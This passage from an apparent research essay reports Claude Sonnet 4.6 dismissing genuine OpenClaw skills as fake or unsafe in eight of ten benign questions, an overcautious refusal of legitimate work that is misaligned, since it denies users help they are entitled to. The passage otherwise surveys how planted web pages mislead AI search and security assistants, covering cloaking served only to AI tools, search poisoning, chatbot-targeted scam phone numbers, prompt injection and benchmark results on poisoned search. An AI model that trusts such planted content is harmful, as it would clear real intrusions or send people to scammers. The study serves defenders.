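Companies also want AI search systems to use their pages, and an industry has grown up to help them write and place content so that these systems retrieve it and repeat it in their answers. This practice is called generative engine optimization (GEO). If its methods work, attackers can use them too.

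*GEO* (2023), the paper that introduced the term, reported methods that raised a source's visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. Adding citations, quotations and statistics worked especially well, and a fake threat report could easily contain all three.

Later work has mostly failed to confirm this. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendation and question answering. They measured whether the model cited a document earlier after it was rewritten. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant gain, all of them in product recommendation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, none did. In question answering, adding statistics moved documents later in the citation order, by an average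 of 0.8 places for those on debate topics.

Position in the model's input mattered much more than style. The most successful rewrite, adding a summary to the top of a shop's product description, moved it up by about 0.4 places. Putting the original description first moved it up by 2.8 places.

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement, because *GEO*'s main results counted how many words of the answer were about a source. Puerto and colleagues argue that this doesn't show which source the model prefers, and that *GEO*'s own figures look worse when adjusted for position. A critical survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), rejects the 40% as a general claim because it was the best result on one measure in one set-up. The survey also warns that rewriting a page to appeal to the model can make it harder to retrieve.

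These experiments gave the model a fixed set of documents, so they provide little evidence about whether a search would have found the rewritten page. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tries to address this with a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the real web and records how AI search engines rank them.

Chen and Koudas looked at which existing pages the engines cited over 90 days. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, a common GEO recommendation, received 18% more citations than pages without one. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website. Popular websites were more likely to have such blocks, and they earned more citations for other reasons.

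Similarity between the page and the question did predict citations. Within a website, pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) closer to users' questions received about 15% more citations, and the effect for titles was similar. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. How often and how high the page appeared in ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%.

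Most of the advice on sale is therefore probably worthless to an attacker, and the useful part is obvious. A page about a domain should name the domain and answer the question an investigator would ask. The fake post in the previous section did both in its title. Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains from rewriting shrink as more competitors adopt the same method. That should discourage companies with many competitors, such as keyboard sellers, but an attacker in a data void has none.

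### A different page for the AI reader

Cloaking, in which a website shows different content to different visitors, reduces the risk that a threat researcher will notice a fake post published early. It is an old trick for deceiving search engines. It works on both search engines and AI tools because a program that requests a page normally sends a short label identifying itself, and the server can use that label to choose its reply.

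SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two tests from October 2025. SPLX sells AI security products, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. In one test, it built a website for an invented designer that showed human visitors an ordinary portfolio but gave AI tools a profile accusing her of sabotaging products. Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the accusations, as did other AI tools. According to SPLX, neither ChatGPT nor the AI search service Perplexity noticed the discrepancy.

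The other test used five invented job applicants. Four of the résumés were the same for humans and AI tools, but the fifth had inflated titles and achievements that only AI tools could see. Atlas gave that applicant 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the model downloaded copies of the versions that humans saw, she scored 26 and came last. The other four applicants' scores didn't change, so the difference very likely came from the altered résumé rather than from the switch to local files.

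The test shows that an AI tool and a person can visit the same address and receive different documents, and that the tool cannot detect this. A recruiter who clicked the link to check would have found only the weak résumé. The jump in score from 26 to 88 is weak evidence about the effect of cloaking itself, because a better résumé should get a better score.

In a security investigation, an attacker could show the assistant a report clearing the domain and show everyone else an ordinary page about browser extensions. An assistant that relies on Google's or Bing's index would be harder to fool this way, because the attacker would also have to show the false text to those companies' crawlers, and search engines have fought this practice, known as cloaking, for years. An assistant that opens pages itself doesn't have that protection. If the assistant doesn't keep a copy of the text it read, an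 analyst who reviews the case later may be unable to find out why it closed the alert.

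## Search poisoning and malicious advertising campaigns

Criminals were putting false pages in front of searchers long before security assistants existed. In search engine optimization (SEO) poisoning, they manipulate rankings so that harmful or false pages appear high in the results. In malicious advertising, they pay for the position. The campaigns below aim to make money from searchers or break into their computers, not to fool investigators. But their operators have to get a false page to rank and keep it away from people who would report it, as does anyone planting a fake threat report.

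### Gootloader's legal paperwork

Gootloader is a loader, a small piece of malware that brings in other malware. Its operators target people looking for legal documents. According to The Hacker News' *GootLoader Is Back, Using a New Font Trick to Hide Malware* (2025), the security company Huntress found that Bing searches for phrases such as "missouri cover utility easement roadway" were leading people to Gootloader files. Such phrases are close to data voids, which are search terms with few reliable results.

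The operators first break into legitimate websites that run on WordPress, a popular publishing system, and add pages written around such phrases. TecnetOne's *Gootloader malware returns more stealthily* quotes an independent researcher who counted thousands of keywords on more than 100 websites. The visitor sees what looks like a forum thread answering their question. Cyber Security News' *Gootloader Malware Employs Blackhat SEO Techniques To Attack Victims* describes this trick, citing research by Sophos. The visitor then downloads a ZIP archive that supposedly contains the document, and the malware inside it can bring in ransomware or password-stealing programs. Huntress saw three infections after 27 October 2025, and in two of them intruders took over the domain controller, the server that manages a company's user accounts, within 17 hours.

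The font trick in the title hides the names of the files on offer from programs that read the page's text. The page uses a custom font that draws some characters as others, so a person sees a sensible file name while a program reads different text. An attacker could use a similar font in reverse, to give a program a false statement that no human visitor sees.

Search poisoning operators target thousands of phrases because they can't know which document the next victim will need. An attacker who plants a page about their own domain only has to target the domain's name. A fake forum thread also has to persuade someone to download and open a file, while an attack on an assistant could need only the false answer in the thread.

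### A server with a different page for Google

*UAT-8099*, from Cisco's threat research team Talos, describes a Chinese-speaking group that makes money by sending people to gambling sites and advertisements. Talos first identified the group in April 2025. The group breaks into Microsoft IIS web servers with a good reputation in their region, including those of universities, technology firms and telecoms companies in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Canada and Brazil. It installs malware named BadIIS, and then a legitimate security tool to keep other criminals out.

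BadIIS checks each page request for the type of program that sent it and the site the visitor came from. In one version that Talos analysed, the response depends on both.

| Who asks for the page | What the server returns |
|---|---|
| Google's crawler, at an address containing a word such as "casino" or "deposit" | A page fetched from the criminals' own server |
| Google's crawler, in a separate ranking step | Content with many links to other pages the criminals want to promote |
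| A person arriving from a Google search, at an address containing such a word | A page with a script that redirects them, often to a gambling site |
| A person arriving from a Google search who hits an error page | The error page with a similar script |
| Anyone else | The site's ordinary page |

The group wants reputable servers for their links. Google treats links from other sites as a sign that a page matters, but it also judges their quality and can penalise a page that collects poor ones. Links from a university's server look like good ones. The behaviour in the last row protects the operation, because an administrator who types in the site's address sees nothing wrong. Other versions of the malware replace pages for everyone, which the owner would presumably notice much sooner.

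The same server could show Google's crawler a fake threat report and everyone else the university's usual page. Talos saw the group active again from August 2025 into early 2026, so its cloaking presumably still gets past Google. Relying on Google's index therefore gives an assistant only partial protection.

Elastic Security Labs' *BADIIS to the Bone* counts more than 1,800 affected Windows servers worldwide, some at governments and educational institutions, and links the activity to the group Cisco Talos named. Talos' *UAT-10147* describes another Chinese-speaking group that combines ranking fraud with data theft. The group's target list held about 170,000 web addresses, and it used AI tools to write and test attack scripts.

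### Fake updates and paid positions

SocGholish, a criminal operation active since at least 2018, also uses hijacked WordPress sites. It redirects some visitors to a fake browser update page, and the "update" gives the criminals access to the visitor's computer. They have allegedly passed this access to other groups, including the Russian group Evil Corp. Jia and colleagues disguised their invented domain in a similar way.

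In June 2026, police in several countries took down 106 of the operation's servers and domains. Dutch police also removed its malware from 14,971 websites, according to Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that warns the owners of hacked systems. Shadowserver also analysed a much larger set of sites, covering 1,134,542 domains, whose passwords the criminals had obtained. This gives an idea of how many sites' reputations an attacker could exploit.

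SocGholish also uses domain shadowing, which could mislead an investigator without any false page. The criminals get into the account that controls a legitimate company's domain and quietly add a subdomain, an address under the main one, that points to their own server. If the laptop in the accounts department connected to one of these subdomains, a search for the main domain would return genuine pages about the company, and an assistant that ignored the difference between the two addresses could clear the connection based on those pages.

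Advertising is a quicker way to the top of the results. The Hacker News reports that earlier in 2025, Gootloader's operators used Google Ads to reach people searching for legal templates and sent them to hijacked WordPress sites. Some criminals steal advertising accounts so that other people pay for the ads. TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* describes a campaign, uncovered by the security company Island, that offers advertisers fake AI marketing tools and asks them to connect their Google accounts. A fake login window then appears, and a human operator watches the login in real time and chooses which screen the victim sees next. A stolen advertising account comes with a stored payment method and an approved budget, and a manager's account may give access to several clients' accounts.

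Download pages reached through poisoned search results or malicious ads often imitate well-known software. Sophos, which investigates alerts for its customers, reviewed a year of cases it had tagged as AI activity. Its *Fake AI, real malware* reports that 34 of them were confirmed, nearly all involving fake versions of legitimate AI sites or software.

Paid ads are probably the least effective of these methods against an assistant, because search services built for programs mostly return unpaid results. The ads could still mislead an analyst who checks the assistant's answer in a browser.

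### Login pages in AI answers

Netcraft, a company that detects phishing sites and has them taken down, has twice measured how often AI systems give people a wrong web address. Both reports end by recommending the kind of monitoring Netcraft sells.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by asking where to log in to 50 brands. In one prompt, the user had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 hostnames (full site addresses) on 97 domains. Of these, 64 domains belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

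Netcraft reports that the brands did not control 34% of the 131 hostnames, but its breakdown is for domains, and 33 of 97 is 34%. The test counted each domain once, however often the models named it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If the models gave the right address 99 times and an invented one once, the count would be one right and one wrong.

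The models gave these wrong answers without anyone planting them, but a criminal could have registered one of the 28 inactive domains and waited for visitors. Netcraft says smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, probably because less about them appears in the models' training data. The same report describes a live case in which Perplexity, asked for the Wells Fargo login page, listed first a phishing page hosted on Google's free website service. Netcraft insists that AI, not search optimization, caused this, but it doesn't analyze how the page came to be listed first.

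Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) tested services that search the web. In June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link, and about 58 of the 20,706 links (0.28%) were malicious. Perplexity returned the most malicious links, and one Copilot answer gave a fake Wells Fargo login page as its first link.

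The drop from 34% to 1.7% doesn't show a trend, because the first figure includes every domain the brand didn't own and the second includes only links that led to attackers' live sites.

Netcraft presents the 2026 result as evidence that criminals are exploiting generative engine optimization (GEO), but it planted no pages itself and doesn't show that the ones it found were written for AI systems. Ordinary phishing pages that happened to turn up in a search would produce the same numbers. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional ranking attacks, while methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content got into answers. Netcraft doesn't give the rate before the doubling, so the size of the threat is hard to judge.

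In one example of manipulation, a February 2026 stunt, a technology journalist published a page on his own website claiming to be the best in his profession at eating hot dogs, and several major search engines repeated the claim. He had found a data void, a topic with little reliable information online.

### Dark Sourcery's telephone numbers

The evidence of deliberate planting is better for telephone scams. In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security reported a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery, in which scammers plant false support contacts for chatbots to repeat. Its researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*.

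The scammers publish posts, PDF files and reviews that give their own number as a company's support line. They put emojis and unusual characters in the numbers to get past filters, but AI systems still read them as phone numbers. ilSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the scammers combine authoritative-looking sites, such as those of universities, with forums and social networks, so a false number seems to have several independent sources. Thousands of new posts appear daily, and cached copies on services such as archive.org stay available after a website removes the original.

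Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details.

The figure of 374 is the number of brands the scammers targeted. It doesn't show how often a chatbot repeated a false phone number or how many people called one. The count comes from Vigilance, which built a system to find these attacks and gains if businesses think the problem is large and neglected.

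Several reports describe scam support numbers appearing in search results and AI answers. The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google* (2026) describes how Marcia Hannon tried to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six elderly travellers in July 2026. She called a number that Google displayed, signed a card authorisation for the supposed agent and received an alert for a $4,500 charge, which American Express stopped. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026) recounts that, in the same investigation, Google's AI Mode gave a scam number as Swiss's "Primary US escalation line" and cited a hacked fertility clinic's website. A false Royal Caribbean number was traced to a hacked page on a US federal government site. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found scam numbers in searches for payment apps' support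 lines, aimed at people trying to report a fraud.

Vigilance's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Google's position is understandable, since such programmes mainly pay for flaws in software, and here the software worked as designed on bad material. OpenAI's reason is weaker, because a scam can succeed even if only some answers contain the false number. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said nobody had breached their systems and the problem wasn't theirs. A defender who traced a wrong verdict to a planted page might get similar replies.

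### When the page only has to be read

All of these campaigns need the victim to act after seeing the false page, by opening a file, typing in a password or making a phone call, and many people will stop before that point. A planted verdict succeeds as soon as the assistant reads it and accepts it as true.

A planted verdict is easier to produce than a typical search-poisoning scam because its author needs no malware, copy of a bank's login page or call centre, and can use existing methods of getting into search results. Cisco Talos' *From PDB strings to MaaS* concludes that one strain of BadIIS is probably sold or shared among several Chinese-speaking groups and comes with a tool for customising it. None of the reports describes anyone using BadIIS to plant a threat report.

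A planted page, however, helps an intruder only if there is an intrusion worth protecting and an assistant investigates that particular domain. An intruder also needs a higher success rate than a scammer does. If 1.7% of answers sent people to a fake bank, a scammer would reach 1,700 of every 100,000 people who asked. An intruder may face only one investigation, and a 1.7% chance of surviving it would be almost no help. The intruder should do far better than that in a data void, since Netcraft asked about some of the best-known companies in the world. Rates from scam campaigns are therefore a poor guide to how often a planted verdict would work.

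Scams are easier to notice than a security assistant misled by a false page, because they leave victims and records such as unusual calls and disputed payments. Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support* reports on an investigation by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK into three phone numbers that scammers had planted for AI answers to pick up. The telephone companies Telenor and Telia had registered more than 5,000 calls to them since 1 September, over 900 of which lasted more than ten minutes. Telia then ended its contract with the firm that had rented out two of the numbers.

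Defences against scams are also much less effective against pages of false statements. A scanner can recognise a malicious file or an imitation login form, but these pages contain neither. They are also harder to remove. The researcher who tracks Gootloader shut it down on 31 March 2025 by sending abuse reports to internet providers and hosting companies, though it was back within months. A hosting company can check a complaint about a malicious ZIP file, but to act on a complaint that a blog post is wrong about a domain, it would have to settle a technical dispute, and it may reasonably decline.

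Sometimes the host site is a clue that a page is fake. A fertility clinic has no reason to publish an airline's telephone number or a malware analysis. After The Points Guy's columnist alerted Rutgers University, its IT staff found and removed fraudulent files from its website. A fake security report on a university's server would look less out of place, because universities publish security research.

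## How much models believe a page that lies

An attacker who gets a planted page into the search results still needs the model to believe it. Researchers measure belief by placing a false page among genuine ones and counting how often its claim appears in the model's answer. Most fake the search results so that no real user sees the page. The published rates range from 0% to above 90%, depending on the model, the set-up and the claim.

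### One false page among six results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with 300 test cases run on 17 models. Each case pairs a harmless question with a false page that a language model wrote. When the agent searches Google, the researchers add the false page after five real results. If the agent searches again, it gets only real results, so it has a chance to discover that the page misled it.

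The researchers put the models into three kinds of agent. A single-search agent sends the user's exact question to Google and answers from the results. A multi-search agent writes its own queries and can search up to three times. A deep-research agent splits the question into parts, searches for each, reviews its findings and can repeat the cycle up to three times.

There are 60 cases for each of five risks. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over all 17 models. This rate is the share of runs in which the false page had its intended effect on the answer.

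| Risk | What the false page does | Single search | Multi-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Pushes a product whatever its quality | 65.3% | 45.1% |
| Bias | Supports a stereotype | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| Harmful output | Offers dangerous advice | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Prompt injection | Instructs the model to include certain text | 55.3% | 45.5% |
| Misinformation | States something false or unsupported | 72.9% | 61.4% |
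| All five | | 63.1% | 49.3% |

Without the false page, the agents gave such answers in only 0.81% of runs, so the page caused nearly all of them.

These rates are high partly because of how Dong and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, was misled by the false page and answered safely without it, which left 60 of 318 misinformation drafts. The 72.9% is therefore the rate on questions where Qwen3-8B had already failed, and an arbitrary false page would mislead models less often. But the researchers did not tell the model that wrote the pages to be persuasive, and when they did, the success rate rose noticeably.

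Models differed widely in how often they went along with the false page. In the single-search agent, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 90.5% of runs and GPT-5 in 18.4%. When the models could write their own queries, the rate fell to 5.0% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest in the study.

Five of the models ran in all three kinds of agent, so their results can be compared directly. Their average rate for prompt injection dropped from 68% in the single-search agent to about 10% in the deep-research agent, which does more searching and reviewing. For misinformation it dropped only from 80% to 57%. Deep research doesn't always help, since GPT-5-mini did worse as a deep-research agent (16.1% over all risks) than with up to three searches of its own (4.9%).

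Dong and colleagues also tried two simple defences on single-search agents. Adding a reminder to the prompt that some websites may be unreliable barely helped. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to filter out suspicious search results before the agent read them. The filter caught 44.2% of the false pages and cut the attack's success rate roughly in half for the two agents they tested. Most of the pages it caught looked obviously unreliable, which a careful attacker would avoid.

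GPT-4.1-mini did the filtering, and the same model was misled by 90.5% of the attacks when it was answering questions. It can often recognise a bad source if that is its only task, but it doesn't use that ability when the task is to be helpful. An assistant may therefore apply quite different levels of scrutiny depending on whether an analyst asks it to "assess this source" or "assess this alert".

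To explain why GPT-5-mini resists so well, the researchers examined summaries of its reasoning in 842 runs. The false page succeeded in 15% of runs where the summary discussed how credible the sources were, and in 35% of runs where it didn't. They also report that the attack succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs where the summary did not reflect the search results, but this figure looks like a mistake. It implies 274 successful attacks overall, while their other two tallies of the same runs give 150. Swapping 151 and 27 in the table brings the total back to 150. The attack would then have succeeded in 27 of the 178 runs, about the same rate as in the other runs.

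### A wrong answer with a document to support it

*Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the business software company Salesforce, focuses on factual questions with one right answer. Salesforce took 641 questions from BrowseComp, a set of puzzles that usually require many searches. It collected wrong answers that other models had given to these questions, then had a model write an authoritative-sounding document supporting each wrong answer. The agents it tested ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI.

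Some of the documents even contradicted themselves. In Salesforce's example, a document states that Google bought Instagram, then describes how Instagram became central to Facebook's advertising.

When Salesforce forced a planted document into the agent's search results, about 80% of the final answers matched the planted answer word for word, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. It made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. Salesforce then mixed the planted documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and let the agents search it. The larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. In a third version, the attacker didn't know the exact question and planted three documents about separate facts in the question. The attack still worked 18.5% of the time.

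If the larger model believed the document about as often in both settings, it must have found it on only about 29% of the questions when it searched the big collection (22.9 divided by 80). The attacker's main problem was getting the document found. That problem mostly goes away for a domain that nobody has written about, so the 80% figure is probably more relevant there.

The agents also searched less after reading a planted document and reported more confidence in their answers. According to Salesforce, they switched from looking for an answer to checking the one they had, and often kept it even when they found nothing to support it. A case with few searches and high confidence would look easy to an analyst glancing at the log.

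Salesforce advertises its own "trust layer" for agents on the same page, so it has a reason to make the problem look bad. The questions were also hard for these models, which got only about one in five right without interference, so the planted answer usually didn't replace a correct one.

### Pages written to win a comparison

A preference manipulation attack is text on a web page, or in a plug-in's description, that leads a model to favour the attacker's product over its rivals. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested such attacks on live services in 2024. They set up 50 pages about invented products on their own site and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between these and real products. Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time when its page was ordinary and 59.4% when the page was manipulated,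 slightly more often than it recommended real cameras from Nikon and Fujifilm (57.9%).

Most of the manipulated pages were prompt injections containing hidden instructions, and Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported them. But some attacks worked without any instructions. For plug-ins, mild praise such as calling a news source the best on the internet had no effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plug-in or its competitors led the model to choose it.

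Nestaas and colleagues also put an injection on one site to promote a different one. This worked on Bing at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes the answer never mentioned the page with the injection, so an analyst who checked every citation would have missed the cause.

Attacks that contain no instructions are hard to block. Nestaas and colleagues point out that a shop describing its phones in the words customers search for is following ordinary advice on search ranking. To identify such a page as an attack, a filter would have to check whether its claims are true.

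### Why a lie is a security problem

Schlichtkrull calls for agents to check facts because of the same difficulty. He notes that the designers of one injection defence explicitly exclude attacks that do not affect how data flows through the system. A false statement that changes only the content of an answer is such an attack.

To see how vulnerable agents were, he gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios on topics such as charities, finance, law and health. In each, a search has returned a misleading document and the agent must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The models included 88.6% of the documents on average. The most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%, and three models included 98.3%. The models included fake charities 99.5% of the time. The scenarios gave the agent little to go on besides the document itself, so this is closer to a test of how much models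 trust documents by default than of how well they do research.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for his argument in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each calling for a recommendation, and replaced up to three of ten search results with planted ones promoting a particular brand. In one comparison, they hid text in a page's code, where a human visitor wouldn't see it, and changed only whether the text gave an order or stated false evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, the orders worked 2.3% of the time and the false evidence 18.2%. Most of the other models ignored both, but false claims in plain view worked much more often on average.

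| What the attacker plants | 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One page with a hidden order | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| One page with hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search extract above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that agree and seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

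Developers have apparently trained models to distrust orders in web pages, and the training works. The attacks that still succeed contain no orders.

Planted false pages are a security problem as well as a search quality problem, because a lie can have the same effect as a command on an assistant that can close alerts. Google took roughly the view that the planted phone numbers were a search quality problem when it ruled them out of scope for its reward programme. Nobody can patch a lie the way they patch a software flaw, but a company that treats the problem as one of answer quality will test its assistant on errors that turn up by chance, while an attacker chooses the errors and puts them where they will do harm.

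### What makes a claim convincing

**Relevance.** Models favour text that closely matches the question. Nestaas and colleagues found that when a user asked Bing for the best camera, an injection describing the attacker's camera in those same words made it the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. Accurate text can also mislead models. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then planted accurate documents that answered the altered versions. Search agents gave those answers to the original questions often enough to lower their accuracy by 5.9 points on average, and by 17.3 points in the worst of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The equivalent in an investigation would be an accurate page about a similar domain, or about the same domain's previous owner.

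Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with one, two or three planted pages supporting the same claim. The attack worked 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. The pages imitated different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum. Several copies of the same institutional page did not help the attacker. So the model discounted repetition but treated pages in different styles as independent sources. An attacker can easily produce such pages.

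**Apparent authority.** A single page with an official-looking address, invented credentials and academic formatting misled models 14.2% of the time on average. Authority seems to work best when other pages cite it. When a review cited the institutional page and a forum post cited both, the average rate was 37.2%. The ten models from companies other than Google were at least as vulnerable to this chain as to three pages that simply agreed. A fake threat report from a plausible security firm would have the same structure if a blog and a forum thread quoted it.

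Models can take a source's record into account if they are given it. When Schlichtkrull gave his models a short critical note on each source, the share of misleading documents that GPT-4.1 relayed fell from 90% to 25%. But he wrote those notes himself, and an agent investigating a security firm that an attacker invented last month may find no information for such a note.

**Lack of prior knowledge.** *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that they could learn the answers only by searching. Putting one false article at the top of the first search's results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's earlier o3 model from 48.4% to 16.7%. The true articles were all still available, and the agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. GPT-5 used 6.61 rounds on average, about the same as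 the 6.45 it used without the false article.

People with the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, although this was a small sample from one world. Anyone who compared a few sources could evidently answer the questions.

GPT-5 is also one of the most resistant models in Dong and colleagues' test, where it followed the false page in 5.0% of multi-search runs. Prior knowledge probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, but not all of it, because they also differ in other ways, including where the false page appears and what counts as failure. On the real web, a model can compare a strange claim with what it learned in training. It has nothing to compare the claim with in an invented world, or when the claim concerns a newly registered domain.

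The order of the results seems to matter less than any of this. Dong and colleagues found that a false page was slightly more effective when it was listed first, Nestaas and colleagues' cross-site attack worked best when listed last, and Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rank.

Users also can't tell from an assistant's confidence that a page has misled it. In Shah and Ozgur's test, the models stayed highly confident as their accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1, and compared those ratings with the ratings of a separate model that had no information about the attack. When the attack succeeded, the models' average rating was 0.61 and the separate model's was 0.30.

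### Whether newer models resist better

Some models clearly believe pages that lie. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months apart in 2025, on the same cases in the single-search agent. The attack succeeded 85.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 18.4% of the time against GPT-5. In Chen and colleagues' June 2026 study of later models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made none of the planted recommendations in 264 attempts, and GPT-5.4-mini made 0.8% of them.

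The improvement isn't general. In the same study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 21.2% of the attacks, Gemini 3.5 Flash 25.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 31.4%. Cheaper models also tend to be easier to fool. DeepSeek's V4-Flash followed 20.1% and its larger V4-Pro 9.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 12.5%. Security vendors have a reason to use small models for routine alerts because they process so many, and customers often can't tell which model they are getting.

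Chen and colleagues' defensive prompt helped more than the reminder did in Dong and colleagues' test. The prompt is longer, draws on guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, and tells the agent to scrutinise sources and cross-check claims. It lowered the failure rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made two of them safer overall but raised Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate on fake institutional pages by 31.8 percentage points, so a vendor can't rely on a published score for the model alone.

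The near-perfect scores did not hold up in a smaller experiment. Chen and colleagues asked models which "skill" (an add-on package for an AI agent) to install for jobs such as payroll or managing an inbox, and planted three pages recommending one that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost never been misled in the main test, recommended the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little in the main test, and the researchers suspect that it was answering from its existing knowledge. That knowledge protects a model on questions about well-known brands of tax software, but it doesn't help with a product category that is only a few months old.

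Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the 18 invented skills. But when the researchers asked ten such questions about OpenClaw without an attack, it dismissed OpenClaw or its genuine skills as fake or unsafe in eight cases and gave a useful answer in none. Part of its resistance came from rejecting things it didn't recognise. A security assistant with that habit would be hard to fool with a planted page, but it would also keep blocking legitimate small businesses.

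### From shopping questions to alerts

None of these experiments tested a model on whether a domain or file was malicious. Dong and colleagues' security questions are ones a consumer or small business might ask, such as which antivirus program is best against ransomware. The skill experiment comes closer, because a wrong answer means installing something. Jia and colleagues' demonstration with the fake update server, which involved one post about one domain, is still the most direct evidence.

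The results could be too optimistic for security work. A model that distrusts a planted recommendation can fall back on a well-known brand, but it has no well-known answer to fall back on when asked whether an unfamiliar domain is safe. It should then answer "inconclusive", but an assistant bought to clear a backlog may be under pressure not to. Dong and colleagues also tested the false page alongside five genuine results, and in a data void there might be none.

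These test results could also overstate the risk, because the agents could only use the web. A security assistant can usually check a page against the company's logs and paid threat intelligence.

None of these percentages can be reliably converted into the chance that a planted page would lead an assistant to dismiss a real intrusion. A company could measure that chance for its own assistant by replaying old alerts that turned out to be real attacks, inserting a planted page into the search results, and counting how many verdicts changed. It would also have to run the same test with harmless alerts and genuine pages, because an assistant that ignores the web entirely would pass the first test.

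## Web pages that rate files and websites as safe

People who come across an unfamiliar file or website often search for its name followed by "is it safe". The results include many reputation pages, which rate a website, file or address as safe or unsafe. An attacker can forge one, but often doesn't need to, because an honest page may describe a different file with the same name, or a website as it was before the attacker started using it.

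### Pages about a file name

Process libraries are websites with a page for each program that might be running on a Windows computer. Many cover svchost.exe, the program Windows uses to run its background services. GlassWire, a company that makes firewall software, publishes a directory of such programs called *Is that .exe file safe?*. Its entry *What is svchost.exe?* reports that on the company's machines in Austin, Texas, the program connected to a server that Microsoft appears to control. The entry also advertises GlassWire's free software, which is presumably why the company writes about Windows files.

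Another process library, file.net, earns money from advertising and partner programmes. *Rating System (Score Guide)* explains how it rates files. The raters consider whether a program hides itself, starts automatically or monitors the keyboard, along with security reports and user complaints. The guide warns that the rating doesn't replace professional malware analysis. A copy of the guide, including the line "Microsoft partner since 2011", is online at an unrelated address. Whoever posted it, the copy shows how easily someone can reproduce such a page.

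Some file libraries let visitors vote on whether to keep or remove a file. On FreeFixer's *What is svchost.exe?*, 100% of voters chose to remove the file, but only two people had voted, so two votes the other way would produce a tie. FreeFixer tells readers not to rely on the poll. The two voters may well have had malware on their machines, but anyone who removed the genuine program would damage Windows.

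A file name is weak evidence because anyone can give a program any name. If an intruder names malware svchost.exe, a search for that name returns accurate pages about Microsoft's program, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a page. *Is Svchost.exe a Virus?*, from the anti-malware vendor Gridinsoft, advises readers to check the file's folder and whether it has a valid Microsoft signature. Those facts come from the computer itself, so a web page can't falsify them.

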